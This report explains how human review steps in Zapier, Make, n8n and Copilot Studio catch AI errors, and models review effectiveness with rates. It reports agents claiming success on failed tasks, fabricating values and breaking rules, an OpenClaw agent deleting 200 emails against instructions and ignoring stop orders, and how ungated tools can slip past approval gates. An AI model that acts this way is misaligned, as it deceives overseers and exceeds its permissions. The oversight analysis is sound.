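# Human review steps in AI automation platforms such as Zapier and Make, and how well they catch AI errors

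## What is a human review step, and how would one tell whether it works?

A no-code automation platform, such as Zapier, Make or n8n, lets people connect the programs they already use (email, spreadsheets, customer databases) and move data between them without writing software. An automation starts from a trigger, such as the arrival of an email, and then carries out one or more actions, such as adding a row to a spreadsheet or sending a message. Zapier's *Learn key concepts in Zap workflows* calls the whole chain a Zap and each pass through it a run. Make's *Glossary* calls the chain a scenario and its steps modules. In this report, "workflow" means either a Zap or a scenario. Once its owner switches a workflow on, it runs whenever the trigger occurs, even if no one is watching.

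More recently, these tools have begun to include AI. *From Review to Reuse* (2026), a study of how people work with AI agents, describes using it both to help people build workflows and to perform particular operations inside them. For example, when a customer emails a small shop, a workflow might look up the customer's order, have an AI model write a reply, and send it through the mail program. Spector (2026), in *Human in the Loop*, a guide on Zapier's blog, describes almost the same workflow, except that it waits for a person after ChatGPT drafts the reply and before Gmail sends it.

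A human review step is a point in an automated workflow where the run waits for someone to approve, edit or reject something. Vendors call it "human in the loop". According to Zapier's *Use Human in the Loop to pause Zap workflows pending human review*, its purpose is to let people validate or correct the workflow's output, or add missing data.

In the shop's workflow, the AI model only writes text, and the builder of the workflow has already decided what happens to that text. An agent, by contrast, is an AI model that chooses its own next actions. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to another program to do something, such as issue a refund or delete a record. If the shop replaced its drafting step with an agent, the agent might search the order database, decide that the customer should get a refund, and request it through the payment program.

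### What can go wrong in an AI step

The clearest failure is an invented fact. Suppose the order lookup returns nothing, but the draft still tells the customer that her parcel left on Tuesday. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reproduces this situation. Each query asks for an exact value that only a tool can supply, and the model calls the tool correctly, but the tool returns an unusable result. In some responses, the model reports the failure. In others, it makes up a value or treats the missing data as a zero or a "none". Neither the customer nor a reviewer who sees only the draft could tell such a reply from a true one.

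Other errors involve tool calls. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, lists incorrect argument values, calls to functions that do not exist and necessary calls that the agent failed to make. It also reports that when a user leaves out a detail that the tool requires, models tend to make up a plausible one instead of asking. If a customer requests a refund without giving an order number, the agent might invent a number and refund the wrong order.

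Omissions are harder to see, since every sentence in the draft may be true. The closest real parallel to the shop's workflow is in medicine. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examines AI-drafted replies that clinicians at Stanford Health Care edit before sending to patients. Its list of 59 possible errors includes incomplete answers and misread questions as well as false statements. A physician found at least one error in 57 of 100 drafts, and 54 of those had errors that were at least partly in the clinical reasoning. The 57% is not the error rate of ordinary drafts, because the researchers took half the sample from drafts that an automated checker had already flagged.

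An AI agent can also choose the right action but apply it to the wrong record or person. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* explains its test of AI agents with an example in which the agent has to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The customer database also holds deals with Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation. The spreadsheet with the customer's tier has an old row that conflicts with a newer one, and the rule for choosing the team is in an email that the agent must find. An agent that uses the old row sends the notice to the wrong people.

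How often such things happen depends heavily on the task. Shepard and Salimans (2026), in *AutomationBench*, the paper behind that test, found that even a small model completed 97% of simple tasks with explicit instructions. On the benchmark itself, which is deliberately hard, no model reached 10% in April 2026. By November the best scores ranged from 39% on human-resources tasks to 68% on operations tasks. Shepard and Salimans also found that in 72% to 91% of failures, depending on the model, the agent reported success. An agent's own report of success is therefore poor evidence for a reviewer. Agents also took actions they should not have. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), which describes an independent run of the benchmark, found that every model broke business rules, between 0.46 and 1.26 times per task. All of these results come from simulated companies, on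 tasks harder than answering a customer about a parcel.

The error rate also depends on the review standard. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors in three AI products that write up medical consultations, shows that the share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when only the standard changed. An operator therefore has to define an error before counting errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a workable rule that a defect is whatever the owner of the task would send back.

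### Before or after, a text or an action

A review step lets a person stop an error before it does harm. An AI-drafted reply waits in a queue, and if the reviewer rejects it, the customer never sees it. In an audit, somebody reads last week's sent replies and notes which were wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its framework for human oversight. Real-time oversight can halt or change a single output, while systemic oversight covers many outputs together and leads to changes in the system. In the paper's medical example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, while a system designer watches for a slow decline in the model's accuracy. An audit happens too late to stop a wrong email, but it can show that the drafting step gets delivery dates wrong every time an order ships in two parcels, which a reviewer who handles one message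 at a time might never notice.

Review also depends on what the reviewer is checking. A drafted reply is the whole output, and the reviewer can compare it with the customer's question and the order. With an agent, the reviewer may be checking a tool call instead. n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* describes a workflow that pauses when the agent selects a tool and sends the reviewer the tool's name and the parameters for the call. If the reviewer approves, the tool runs with exactly those parameters, while a denial cancels the action and is reported to the agent. n8n recommends this for actions that nobody can reverse, such as deleting data, making purchases or sending messages to outsiders. It also points out that an operator can require review for selected tools only, which is more precise than checking the agent's output as a whole.

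A tool call is short, but a reviewer may need to know more to judge it than to judge a paragraph. For example, a request to mark "Meridian Corporation" as won looks correct to anyone who doesn't know that there are three Meridians. What a review can prevent also depends on when it happens. Zapier's *Add approval steps to your agent's instructions* describes two options. The builder can instruct the agent to ask for confirmation at a certain point, or can place a review step directly after the agent in the workflow. A review step after the agent can hold back the rest of the workflow, but it can't prevent anything the agent has already done.

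### Five rates and one count

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat finding faulty AI outputs as a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people tell a signal from noise. A reviewer can miss an error or see one where there is none, and both happen. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites people who rely on a system too much and overlook its mistakes, and people who trust it too little, or themselves too much, and override accurate outputs.

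Suppose the shop's workflow drafts 1,000 replies and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer reads every draft, recognises 60% of the wrong ones, and mistakenly objects to 4% of the good ones. These percentages are illustrative, but experiments have measured real ones for similar tasks. Assume for now that any draft the reviewer objects to is not sent.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
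| Wrong drafts | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Correct drafts | 912 | 38 | 950 |
| All drafts | 932 | 68 | 1,000 |

Five rates describe this table:

- The error rate, q, is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone reviews them: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- The catch rate, s, is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer who looks at them recognises as wrong: 30 of 50, or 60%.
- The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer marks as wrong: 38 of 950, or 4%.
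- The escape rate is the share of all outputs that leave the workflow wrong despite the review: 20 of 1,000, or 2%. In symbols it is q(1 − s), the expression that Lijo also uses.
- The approval rate is the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer approves, rightly or wrongly: 932 of 1,000, or 93.2%.

The reviewer stops more correct drafts than wrong ones, 38 against 30, even with a false-alarm rate of 4%, because correct drafts are nineteen times as common. If only 1% of drafts were wrong and the reviewer performed the same, they would stop six wrong drafts and about 40 correct ones.

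The approval rate is the easiest of the five to obtain because the platform records it anyway; Spector notes that Zapier logs who approved and rejected what. But it is nearly useless for measuring whether the review works. A perfect reviewer would approve 95% of these drafts. Someone who rejected 68 drafts at random, without reading any, would have the same 93.2% approval rate as the reviewer in the table but would stop three or four of the 50 errors instead of 30.

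Measuring the catch rate requires finding out which drafts were really wrong, including those the reviewer approved. Lijo's method is an independent audit of the finished work by people who do not know how it was done. For a review step, that means rereading a sample of the approved drafts and a sample of the stopped ones without knowing which is which. Another method is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real drafts and count how many the reviewer finds. Small audits can mislead. An operator who rereads 100 of the 932 approved replies should expect to find about two errors, but about one time in ten will find none, which would make the review look flawless.

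An escape rate also needs a baseline. Lijo compares the share of defective work that leaves the AI-assisted process with the share that leaves the same process without AI, and calls the difference excess escaped defects. If the shop's staff used to send 30 wrong replies per thousand when they wrote each one by hand, 20 per thousand is an improvement. If they used to send five, the workflow has added 15 wrong replies per thousand, even with the review step.

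### Recognising an error is only one link

The table assumes that the reviewer sees every draft and that every objection takes effect, but real workflows guarantee neither. The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, warns that merely including a human is unlikely to keep a system from producing wrongful outcomes, and in many cases attributes this to poor implementation or a lack of control over the system. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring and intervention as separate processes. To monitor well, a person must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervening requires the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an available action that fixes the problem.

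For a review step this comes down to a product. Let u be the share of outputs that somebody actually reviews, s the catch rate as before, and a the share of recognised errors that the workflow then really blocks or the reviewer really corrects. The share of errors stopped is

u × s × a

and the escape rate becomes q(1 − u × s × a). The table is the special case in which u and a both equal 1.

Now suppose the shop's reviewer reads 90% of the drafts, the rest go out unread, and 90% of the errors the reviewer recognises are stopped. Of the 50 wrong drafts, the reviewer reads 45 and recognises 27 as wrong. About 24 of those are blocked or corrected. The review therefore stops 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 48.6% of the errors, and about 26 of the 50 wrong drafts reach customers: five that nobody read, 18 that the reviewer read and approved, and two or three that the reviewer recognised as wrong but that went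 out uncorrected.

With two links at 90% each, even a reviewer who recognised every error would stop only 81% of them, and nine or ten wrong replies would still go out. If the reviewer's catch rate stayed at 60%, raising both links to 100% would bring the number of wrong replies that go out back down to 20.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food-benefit payments, also separates detection from correction, but there the AI flags the errors and people correct them. The flagging and correction rates both start at 80%. If either drops to 60% while the other stays at 80%, 17 jurisdictions reach the target for payment errors by reviewing AI-flagged cases alone. If either rises to 100%, 21 do. These results follow from assumed values and are not evidence of how well caseworkers correct errors, but they illustrate that poor correction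 can limit a review process as much as poor detection.

The formula makes the simplifying assumption that unread drafts are wrong as often as the others. If drafts go unread mostly on busy days, when customers write about unusual problems, more errors escape than the formula predicts. Fewer escape if the workflow sends the riskiest drafts to the reviewer and lets routine ones pass. The formula also assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct draft while editing it, but Gaube and colleagues cite research in which human oversight introduced errors.

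Of the three factors, s depends largely on the reviewer and what the reviewer can see, while u and a depend partly on the step's configuration. In Zapier, for instance, the builder chooses whether a run stops or continues when no answer comes in time, and whether it stops or continues after a rejection.

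## How do the review steps in Zapier, Make and n8n work?

Suppose the owner of the small shop builds the email workflow in Zapier. The owner adds a step from Zapier's built-in Human in the Loop app between ChatGPT's draft and Gmail. The app can pause a run to get a reviewer's decision, using its Request Approval action, or to get information, using its Collect Data action.

### One email draft in Zapier

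The owner first chooses what the reviewer will see. According to Zapier, the owner of a Request Approval action writes a message explaining the request, then adds the content to review as a list of named fields, each of which can take its value from an earlier step. If the owner adds only the draft, the reviewer gets a fluent paragraph about a parcel and has to look up the customer's question and the order record somewhere else. The owner can avoid this by adding both as extra fields, which takes a minute.

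When a run reaches the review step, Zapier pauses it and notifies the reviewer by email or Slack. The standard email, as Spector shows it, contains a one-line notice that a Zap needs review and a button that opens the run. An owner who wants the notification to include the draft or the customer's name has to build a second Zap, which starts whenever a review is requested and can send the details to any app that Zapier connects to. For example, it could add a row to a table that reviewers work through at their own pace, or open a ticket in a project tracker.

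The shop's workflow could get stuck in an endless loop, because it starts when an email arrives and the review request is also an email. If both go to the same inbox, each request starts a new run, which drafts a reply to the request and asks for another review. Spector's remedy is a filter that ignores emails from Zapier.

The reviewer clicks the button, logs into a Zapier account and sees two panels. According to Zapier, the left panel shows the time of the request, the names of all reviewers, the due date and the owner's message, and the right panel shows the content. If the owner has allowed editing, the reviewer can correct the text there and save it. The reviewer can also leave a note before clicking "Approve" or "Decline", though the owner can rename these buttons. If the reviewer approves, the run resumes and Gmail sends the reply.

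If the reviewer is slow, Zapier can send a reminder after a period the owner sets. A separate timeout setting controls how long the run waits in total, from one minute to any number of weeks. Administrators can check who reviewed what and when in the account's audit log.

Collect Data has the same notifications, reminders and timeouts, but the reviewer fills in a form instead of giving a verdict. Zapier explains that the owner chooses the fields and their types, so that an email field accepts only email addresses, and can make a field compulsory. Spector uses this action instead of Request Approval in the example of a drafted customer reply, because the reviewer is supposed to add a personal touch. The action can let errors through, because the workflow continues whether the reviewer clicks "Submit" or "Skip". A reviewer who thinks no reply should go out has no button to stop it, although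 the owner can use Paths, Zapier's branching feature, to handle skipped requests differently.

### Zapier settings that let an error through

Two menus in Request Approval decide what happens when the reviewer objects or never answers. If the reviewer declines, the run either continues ("Continue run") or stops ("Stop run"). If the waiting period ends without an answer, the run either continues without one ("Skip and continue") or stops ("End run"). Zapier's *Special step run statuses in Human in the Loop actions* sets out how each combination appears in the history of runs:

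| What the reviewer does | Setting | Later steps | Status of the review step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Any | Run | Success |
| Declines | Continue run | Run | Success |
| Declines | Stop run | Do not run | Filtered |
| Does not answer in time | Skip and continue | Run | Success |
| Does not answer in time | End run | Do not run | Filtered |

A "Success" status therefore means only that the workflow continued. The workflow's owner can't tell from it whether a reviewer approved the draft, rejected it, or never responded. To find out how many drafts someone reviewed, the owner would have to compare the decisions in the audit log with the number of runs that reached the review step.

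The timeout setting involves a trade-off between wrong replies and missing ones. Suppose a reviewer recognises 60% of the errors in the previous section's 1,000 drafts, 50 of which are wrong, and stops or corrects every error they recognise. Suppose also that 100 requests time out, and that 5% of those drafts are wrong, as usual. The reviewer reads the other 900 drafts, of which 45 are wrong, and misses 18 of the errors. "Skip and continue" also sends the five wrong drafts that nobody read, so 23 wrong replies go out. "End run" keeps the number at 18, but 95 customers whose drafts were correct get no reply.

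Those 95 will not restart automatically, because Zapier's automatic replay of failed steps excludes review steps that stopped because of a decline or a timeout. Someone has to notice the stopped run and replay all of it, and then the reviewer has to review it again. A full replay presumably also runs the ChatGPT step again, so the new draft may contain errors that the old one did not.

Either setting is reasonable for a reply about a parcel, but "End run" is safer for a refund because a late refund is easier to correct than a wrong one.

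"Continue run" is useful after a decline when the rejection needs its own follow-up step. In Spector's example of fraud detection, a filter picks out orders above $10,000 and a reviewer investigates each of them. If the reviewer approves the order, the workflow creates an invoice. If the reviewer rejects it as possible fraud, the workflow continues and opens a ticket that records the case. Paths separates the two branches. Without such branches, choosing "Continue run" in the shop's workflow would let Gmail send all 50 wrong drafts, including the 30 that the reviewer had recognised and declined.

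Even with branches, it is easy to get this wrong or to think mistakenly that one has. In *Human in the loop approval not working as expected*, a question on Zapier's community forum, AbnerC (2026) described a Zap with separate paths for approved and declined requests, and reported declining a test request only to see the Zap follow the approved path. A consultant replied that the step always completes successfully and returns the decision as data, so each path needs a rule that checks it. That is correct for "Continue run" but not for "Stop run". AbnerC had already tried such rules. The consultant then suggested that old test data might be to blame, and Zapier's support staff later found that the run had in fact ended with a rejection status. The thread doesn't establish that Zapier ever sent a declined item down the approved path, but it does show that a test in the editor may not settle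 the question. Zapier's "Test step" button only creates sample values and sends no request, so an owner can check whether a decline stops an email by running the live workflow with a harmless draft and declining it.

If the content is read-only in Zapier, a reviewer who finds a wrong delivery date in an otherwise good reply can only approve the error or decline the whole draft. If the reviewer may edit, Zapier keeps the original text and puts the corrected version in a new field whose name begins with "Edited Content". The Gmail step sends whichever field the workflow's owner has connected to it. If that is still the output of the ChatGPT step, the customer receives the wrong date even though the reviewer corrected it. In the product u × s × a, this failure lowers a rather than s, because the reviewer caught the error. One live run with an edited draft and one with an unedited draft would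 expose the problem.

Zapier lets the owner of a Team or Enterprise account name more than one reviewer, but only one person can complete a review. Naming more reviewers improves the odds that somebody answers before the timeout, but it doesn't mean that more than one person checks the draft. An owner who wants a second opinion has to add a second review step.

Zapier's Human in the Loop requires a paid account, and each completed review step uses one task from the plan's allowance. On the Pro plan, owners can send requests only to themselves. A shopkeeper on that plan is both the builder and the only reviewer, so requests pile up or time out whenever the shopkeeper is away, and no one else checks the drafts. On larger plans, every reviewer needs a Zapier account, and the owner has to share the Zap with them.

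Lastly, Zapier does not allow a review step inside or after a loop, which repeats the same actions for every item in a list. Suppose the shop wants to write to 40 customers whose orders are late. A loop could draft the 40 messages, but the owner could not add a review step between drafting and sending. A review before the loop would let someone check the list of customers, but not the messages, which would not exist yet. To have each draft reviewed, the owner would have to start a separate run for each customer.

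### Why Make splits the work into several scenarios

In Make, a run of a workflow (called a scenario) can't wait indefinitely for a reviewer because it times out. *Scenario execution delay*, a thread on Make's community forum, puts the maximum length of a run at 40 minutes plus five minutes' grace. *Scenario timeout after 45 minutes*, another post there, describes this as a hard limit and recommends breaking long scenarios into shorter ones that start each other.

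Make's Human in the Loop app splits a review across two scenarios, so the first can end once it has requested the review. Make's *Connect Human in the loop (Enterprise) integrations* lists four modules, or steps. One creates a review request and returns a web address where the reviewer can find it. Another starts the second scenario when the review is complete and passes on whether the text was approved, adjusted or cancelled. The remaining two cancel a request and list existing ones.

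In Make, a review request contains the text to review. The builder can also add the prompt that produced the text and other data, such as an order record, and choose whether to show each to the reviewer. Both can affect whether the reviewer spots an error. Make has no outcome for a plain rejection or for a request that nobody answers. To find forgotten requests, a builder could run a scheduled scenario that uses the listing module to look for old ones.

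Most users can't use the app. It requires the Enterprise plan, and Make describes it as a closed beta for invited customers only, so the shop would need another review method.

A Make customer could buy a review app from another company. Make's catalogue includes one called Human Approval, and Make's *Connect Human Approval* describes modules that create a request, look up its status and start a scenario when somebody responds. Another app, gotoHuman, works similarly and gives the reviewer a form to submit, according to Make.

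Or it could build the review out of ordinary parts. Martyn, in *Pattern for pausing a Make scenario*, asked Make's community forum how to hold a video draft for a designer's approval, and the replies agree on a design. Applied to the shop, it works like this:

1. The first scenario drafts the reply and stores it in a database with a request number and the status "waiting for review". It sends the reviewer a message with two links, one to approve and one to ask for a revision, and ends.
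2. When the reviewer clicks a link, it calls a webhook, which is a web address that starts a scenario. The call carries the request number and the decision.
3. The second scenario finds the stored draft by its number. After an approval it sends the email. After a request for revision it returns the draft to an earlier stage.

Martyn worried that a reviewer who clicked twice might publish the same thing twice. Someone suggested in reply that the second scenario should first check that the status is still "waiting for review", then change it to "processing approval" before doing anything slow. If the reviewer clicks again, the new run stops because the status has changed. This should deal with nearly all double clicks, but two very quick clicks might still both get through if the second run reads the status before the first has changed it.

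In this Make setup, the builder has to construct everything that Zapier offers as a menu option. If nobody clicks a link, nothing happens, because no run is waiting that could time out. Another reply describes this as an advantage, because the reviewer can take ten minutes or ten days. An error in an unread draft can't reach a customer this way, but a customer might wait ten days for an answer about a parcel, with no failed step to alert the owner. The builder has to add any reminders and deadlines, for example with a scenario that checks every hour for drafts that have waited too long. Editing also has to be added. Two bare links don't allow it, but with a form, or a database record that the reviewer can change before approving, the second scenario could pick up the corrected text.

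### Send and wait in n8n

n8n can pause a workflow and keep it waiting for as long as the reviewer needs. Its review step is an operation that sends a message and waits for the response, and n8n provides it for Slack, Gmail, Microsoft Teams and its own chat window, among others. In n8n's worked example, which closely resembles the shop's workflow, an AI model drafts a reply to a support request, and the reviewer receives the customer's message together with the draft and two buttons, labelled "Send to Customer" and "Revise".

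The reviewer's click only records an answer, approved or not approved, and the workflow resumes either way. The builder has to add a step that reads the answer and chooses a branch. n8n recommends three branches. The workflow first checks whether there is an answer. If there is none, the request has timed out, and the workflow passes it to someone else, such as a manager. Otherwise, the workflow sends the draft if the reviewer approved it, or follows whatever steps the builder has planned for rejected drafts.

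The third branch is necessary because an n8n workflow with a time limit on the wait continues when the time runs out, even though it has no approval data. Without a limit, it waits indefinitely. After a timeout, the builder's rule determines whether the unanswered draft is sent. "If approved, send; otherwise hold" holds it, while "If rejected, discard; otherwise send" sends it. Both rules send approved drafts and stop rejected ones, so a builder who tests the workflow only by clicking the buttons would not notice that they treat unanswered drafts differently.

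n8n suggests a limit of two to four hours for everyday approvals and 24 hours for strategic decisions, and for internal processes it considers not sending the safer default after a timeout. It also advises builders to rehearse the case in which the reviewer is away or the request lands in the spam folder.

Smaller defaults can change what a response means. n8n's Gmail documentation, *Message Operations*, shows that an approval email contains only an approve button unless the builder selects the version that also has a disapprove button. With only an approve button, a reviewer who objects to a draft can only leave the email unanswered, which has the same effect in the workflow as not reading it. If the builder has also set a time limit and no third branch, the draft may go out despite the objection. In n8n's chat window, according to n8n, reviewers can type a message instead of clicking a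 button, but the workflow treats anything they type as a disapproval, even "looks good, send it".

n8n doesn't always record who approved a step. According to its *Approvals*, the standard buttons in Slack are links that open a page in the browser. Nobody can tamper with the links, but anyone who has one can respond. n8n records the decision and the time, but can't tell who responded. A newer version records who responded and lets the builder name the permitted approvers, though n8n still classes it as a preview and advises against relying on it in production. If the builder names no approvers, every member of the Slack channel can approve.

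Sometimes a program, rather than a person, opens an approval link. For more complicated approvals, builders can use a general-purpose step that waits until something calls a particular web address. n8n's version, *Wait*, has an option to ignore bots such as link previewers, which open a link to show a summary of it. Without that option, a previewer could resume the workflow before anyone has read the message. The bare approval links that Martyn's correspondents recommend for Make seem to carry the same risk, since opening the address triggers the decision. A link to a page with a separate confirmation button avoids this.

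A reviewer with only two buttons can't correct a draft, but n8n also lets builders put a form in the middle of a workflow. Its examples are fields for revision notes, labels or reasons. A form with a text box for the corrected reply would let reviewers edit drafts as they can in Zapier, as long as the sending step uses the text from the form.

### A gate on a tool call, and an instruction to ask

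The steps so far suit workflows in which the builder has fixed the order of events. An agent chooses its own actions, so there may be no fixed point at which to place a review. n8n can instead hold selected tool calls for approval. The builder adds the approval step to the connection between the agent and a tool, then picks the channel for the request, which can differ from the one the agent is using to talk to a customer.

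n8n illustrates this with an agent that sends contracts to prospective customers. Somebody asks it to send the standard contract for deal 4521 to a certain address, and before anything leaves, the reviewer sees that the agent wants to use the tool "Send_Contract". That line alone is not much to go on. The likely errors are the wrong deal or the wrong recipient, and the reviewer can catch them only if the message also contains the parameters of the call. The builder writes this message, and n8n supplies placeholders for the tool's name and parameters, so including them is easy, as is leaving them out.

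The reviewer can approve or deny the call but can't correct the address in the request. If the reviewer denies it, the call doesn't run, and the agent decides what to do next. n8n therefore tells builders to state in the agent's instructions which tools need approval and how to respond to a denial, for instance by asking the user for clarification. Without this guidance, the agent might handle the denial badly.

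Many people use a simpler method than a gate and write "ask me before you send anything" into the agent's instructions. When the model follows that instruction, the two methods look identical, since the agent proposes an action and a person approves or rejects it. But the instruction pauses the agent only when the model follows it, whereas with a gate the platform withholds the call regardless of what the model does.

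An agent that is only instructed to wait for approval may act without it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an agent that can manage a person's email and calendar. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest which emails in her main inbox it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails. She ordered it from her phone to stop, but it did not stop, so she ran to the computer hosting it.

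The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue called moving it to her real inbox a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed (2026), *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. Her explanation is that the larger inbox triggered compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. In compaction, the agent's software replaces the earlier parts of a long session with a summary, because an AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If the summary omits the instruction to wait, the model continues without it.

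This is Yue's own account of a single incident, and the cause she gives is her belief, not the finding of an investigation. One incident can't show how often agents disregard such instructions. But her explanation is plausible, and it would account for why weeks of testing gave no warning, since the test inbox may never have been large enough to trigger compaction. Testing an instruction on ten emails shows little about whether an agent will still follow it when handling ten thousand.

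A gate on the delete tool would have held the first deletion for Yue's approval, whatever the model remembered, and she could have refused it from her phone. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) opens with the same incident and concludes that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily enforced. Yan's system places a separate program between the agent and its tools. The program checks every call against the user's rules, then forwards it, blocks it or asks the user.

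However, a gate has no effect on tools it doesn't cover. Yan's program uses an AI model to sort tools by what they can do, such as spending money or deleting things. If the sorting fails or the model is unsure, the program asks the user. But if the model confidently classifies a dangerous tool as harmless, the tool can run without approval. In n8n, the builder decides which tools to gate and can make a similar mistake. For example, if an agent has a gated tool for deleting emails and an ungated one that can send any command to the mailbox, it can delete emails through the second tool without review.

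Zapier's agents fall somewhere between the two methods. A builder can instruct the agent to ask for confirmation or place a review step after the agent. Zapier's *Review run statuses in Zaps* indicates that an agent's request for review pauses the rest of the workflow, much as a Human in the Loop step does. However, the agent still has to follow its instructions and make the request. A review step placed after the agent is enforced, but by then the agent has already acted. If an action can't be undone, a builder could have the agent only propose it, for example by drafting a refund request, and have an ordinary step issue the refund after a Request Approval action.

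Enforcement ensures that a person is asked for approval, but it doesn't prevent them from making the wrong decision. Yue could still have approved the deletions by mistake.

### The platforms compared

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents and workflows in companies that use Microsoft's software, has both kinds of review step. Microsoft describes one action that sends a person questions and uses the answers in later steps, much like Zapier's Collect Data, and another that runs an approval process with several stages. Microsoft labels both as previews. If the builder sends the questions to several people, the first response counts. The approval process comes closest among these products to a built-in second opinion, since Zapier's users have to chain separate review steps to get one. Microsoft lists no timeout setting for either action.

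The table compares the steps as their vendors describe them, together with the do-it-yourself method for Make.

| Review step | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can change | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zapier, Request Approval | The builder's message and the fields the builder selected | Approves or declines; edits the fields if the builder allows it | The run continues or ends after the timeout, as the builder chose |
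| Zapier, Collect Data | The builder's message and a form | Fills in the form or skips it; cannot decline | The run continues or ends after the timeout, as the builder chose |
| Make, Human in the Loop app (closed beta) | The text, and the prompt and additional data if the builder shows them | Approves or adjusts the text | Make lists no outcome for this case |
| Make, separate scenarios | Whatever the builder puts in the message or record | Approves or asks for a revision; edits only if the builder provides a form or record | The draft stays in storage and nothing goes out |
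| n8n, send and wait | The builder's message | Approves or declines, though Gmail shows no decline button by default; a form can collect corrections | The workflow waits indefinitely, or continues without an answer once a time limit expires |
| n8n, gate on a tool call | The tool's name and parameters, if the builder's message includes them | Approves or denies the call; cannot edit it | The call stays on hold |
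| Copilot Studio, request for information | A title, a message and questions | Answers the questions | Microsoft lists no timeout setting |

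## Why do operators add review steps, and what part do error incidents play?

Some organisations have added a human check after an AI error, but such incidents are only one reason operators add review steps. Some builders plan a check before their workflow has sent anything, and companies also cite regulation and the risk of actions they can't undo. The evidence is uneven. Journalists and the companies themselves have documented a handful of incidents, but the surveys come from firms that sell automation or review tools, and the vendors' arguments rest mostly on invented examples.

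### What organisations did after an AI error

The case closest to the shop's workflow is a post on n8n's community forum, *Ever watched your automation fail in real-time with no way to stop it?* In it, shafik, who runs an education platform, describes a chatbot built with n8n to answer students' questions. Late one night, it gave a customer wrong information. Shafik saw the mistake in the execution logs, n8n's record of each run, but had no way to step in. Shafik then built a dashboard that shows the conversations and lets a person take over, and the bot now sounds an alert when it is unsure. Shafik mentions no cost from the error and gives no count of errors before or after the change, and nobody has verified the account.

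The dashboard is not quite a review step, because the bot's answers still go out unless it requests help or somebody happens to be watching. It would catch the original mistake only if the bot had low confidence in that answer, and n8n warns that AI models are confident even when they are wrong. Another forum member suggested having a second AI agent check every answer first. Shafik had considered something similar, but customers in a live chat won't wait ten seconds or more, and the cost would double. A human reviewer would be slower still. An emailed reply about a parcel can wait an hour, so a real review step is much easier to add to email than to chat.

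The best-confirmed case of new human review comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division. In December 2025, one of its services went down after engineers, as a senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times, "let the AI [agent] resolve an issue without intervention". The Stack quotes the remark, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* identifies the tool as Kiro, AWS's tool for writing software. According to Amazon, the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon doesn't say who noticed the problem. It later introduced several safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access", which requires a colleague's check before someone gets access to the live systems.

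TechTarget reports that before the incident, Kiro's users inside AWS did not always have a colleague review the AI's code. It is hard to tell how much the new rule changed because, as The Stack points out, Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. Amazon also has not published any measure of the rule's effect.

Amazon also denies that this was an AI error. It blames a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Reading the agent's change can catch a mistake in the change itself, but a reviewer who reads nothing else could miss that the agent had access it should never have had.

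AI's role is less clear in a second Amazon case, from March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports four serious incidents on the company's shopping website in a single week, including six hours in which customers could not check out or see prices. According to Amazon, only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. The tool had inferred bad advice from an outdated internal wiki, and an engineer followed it. Amazon doesn't say which incident this was or who traced it to the wiki, so this evidence doesn't show that AI caused the six-hour outage and its cost.

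The reports also disagree about what Amazon did next. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on the Financial Times, describes a rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false, and mentions only that it updated its internal guidance. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites internal documents on temporary stricter reviews and more paperwork for critical changes to about 335 systems. Amazon and the press could both be partly right if the stricter reviews apply to every critical change, whether or not AI wrote it, because Amazon would then have tightened human review without a rule specific to AI. Neither Amazon nor the press has reported whether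 errors fell.

The consulting firm Deloitte Australia already had a review process before its error occurred. It wrote a report for the Australian government that contained references to non-existent research papers and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, all apparently AI-generated, according to Paoli (2025). The government department published the report in July 2025. Newsday (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, said he raised the alarm. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of 440,000 Australian dollars (about US$290,000), and a corrected version appeared in October.

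In its letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". It mentioned action under its internal policies but named no new check whose results could be measured. The factor that failed in the product u × s × a seems to have been u, the share of outputs that somebody reviews, and a better reviewer would not have helped if no review took place.

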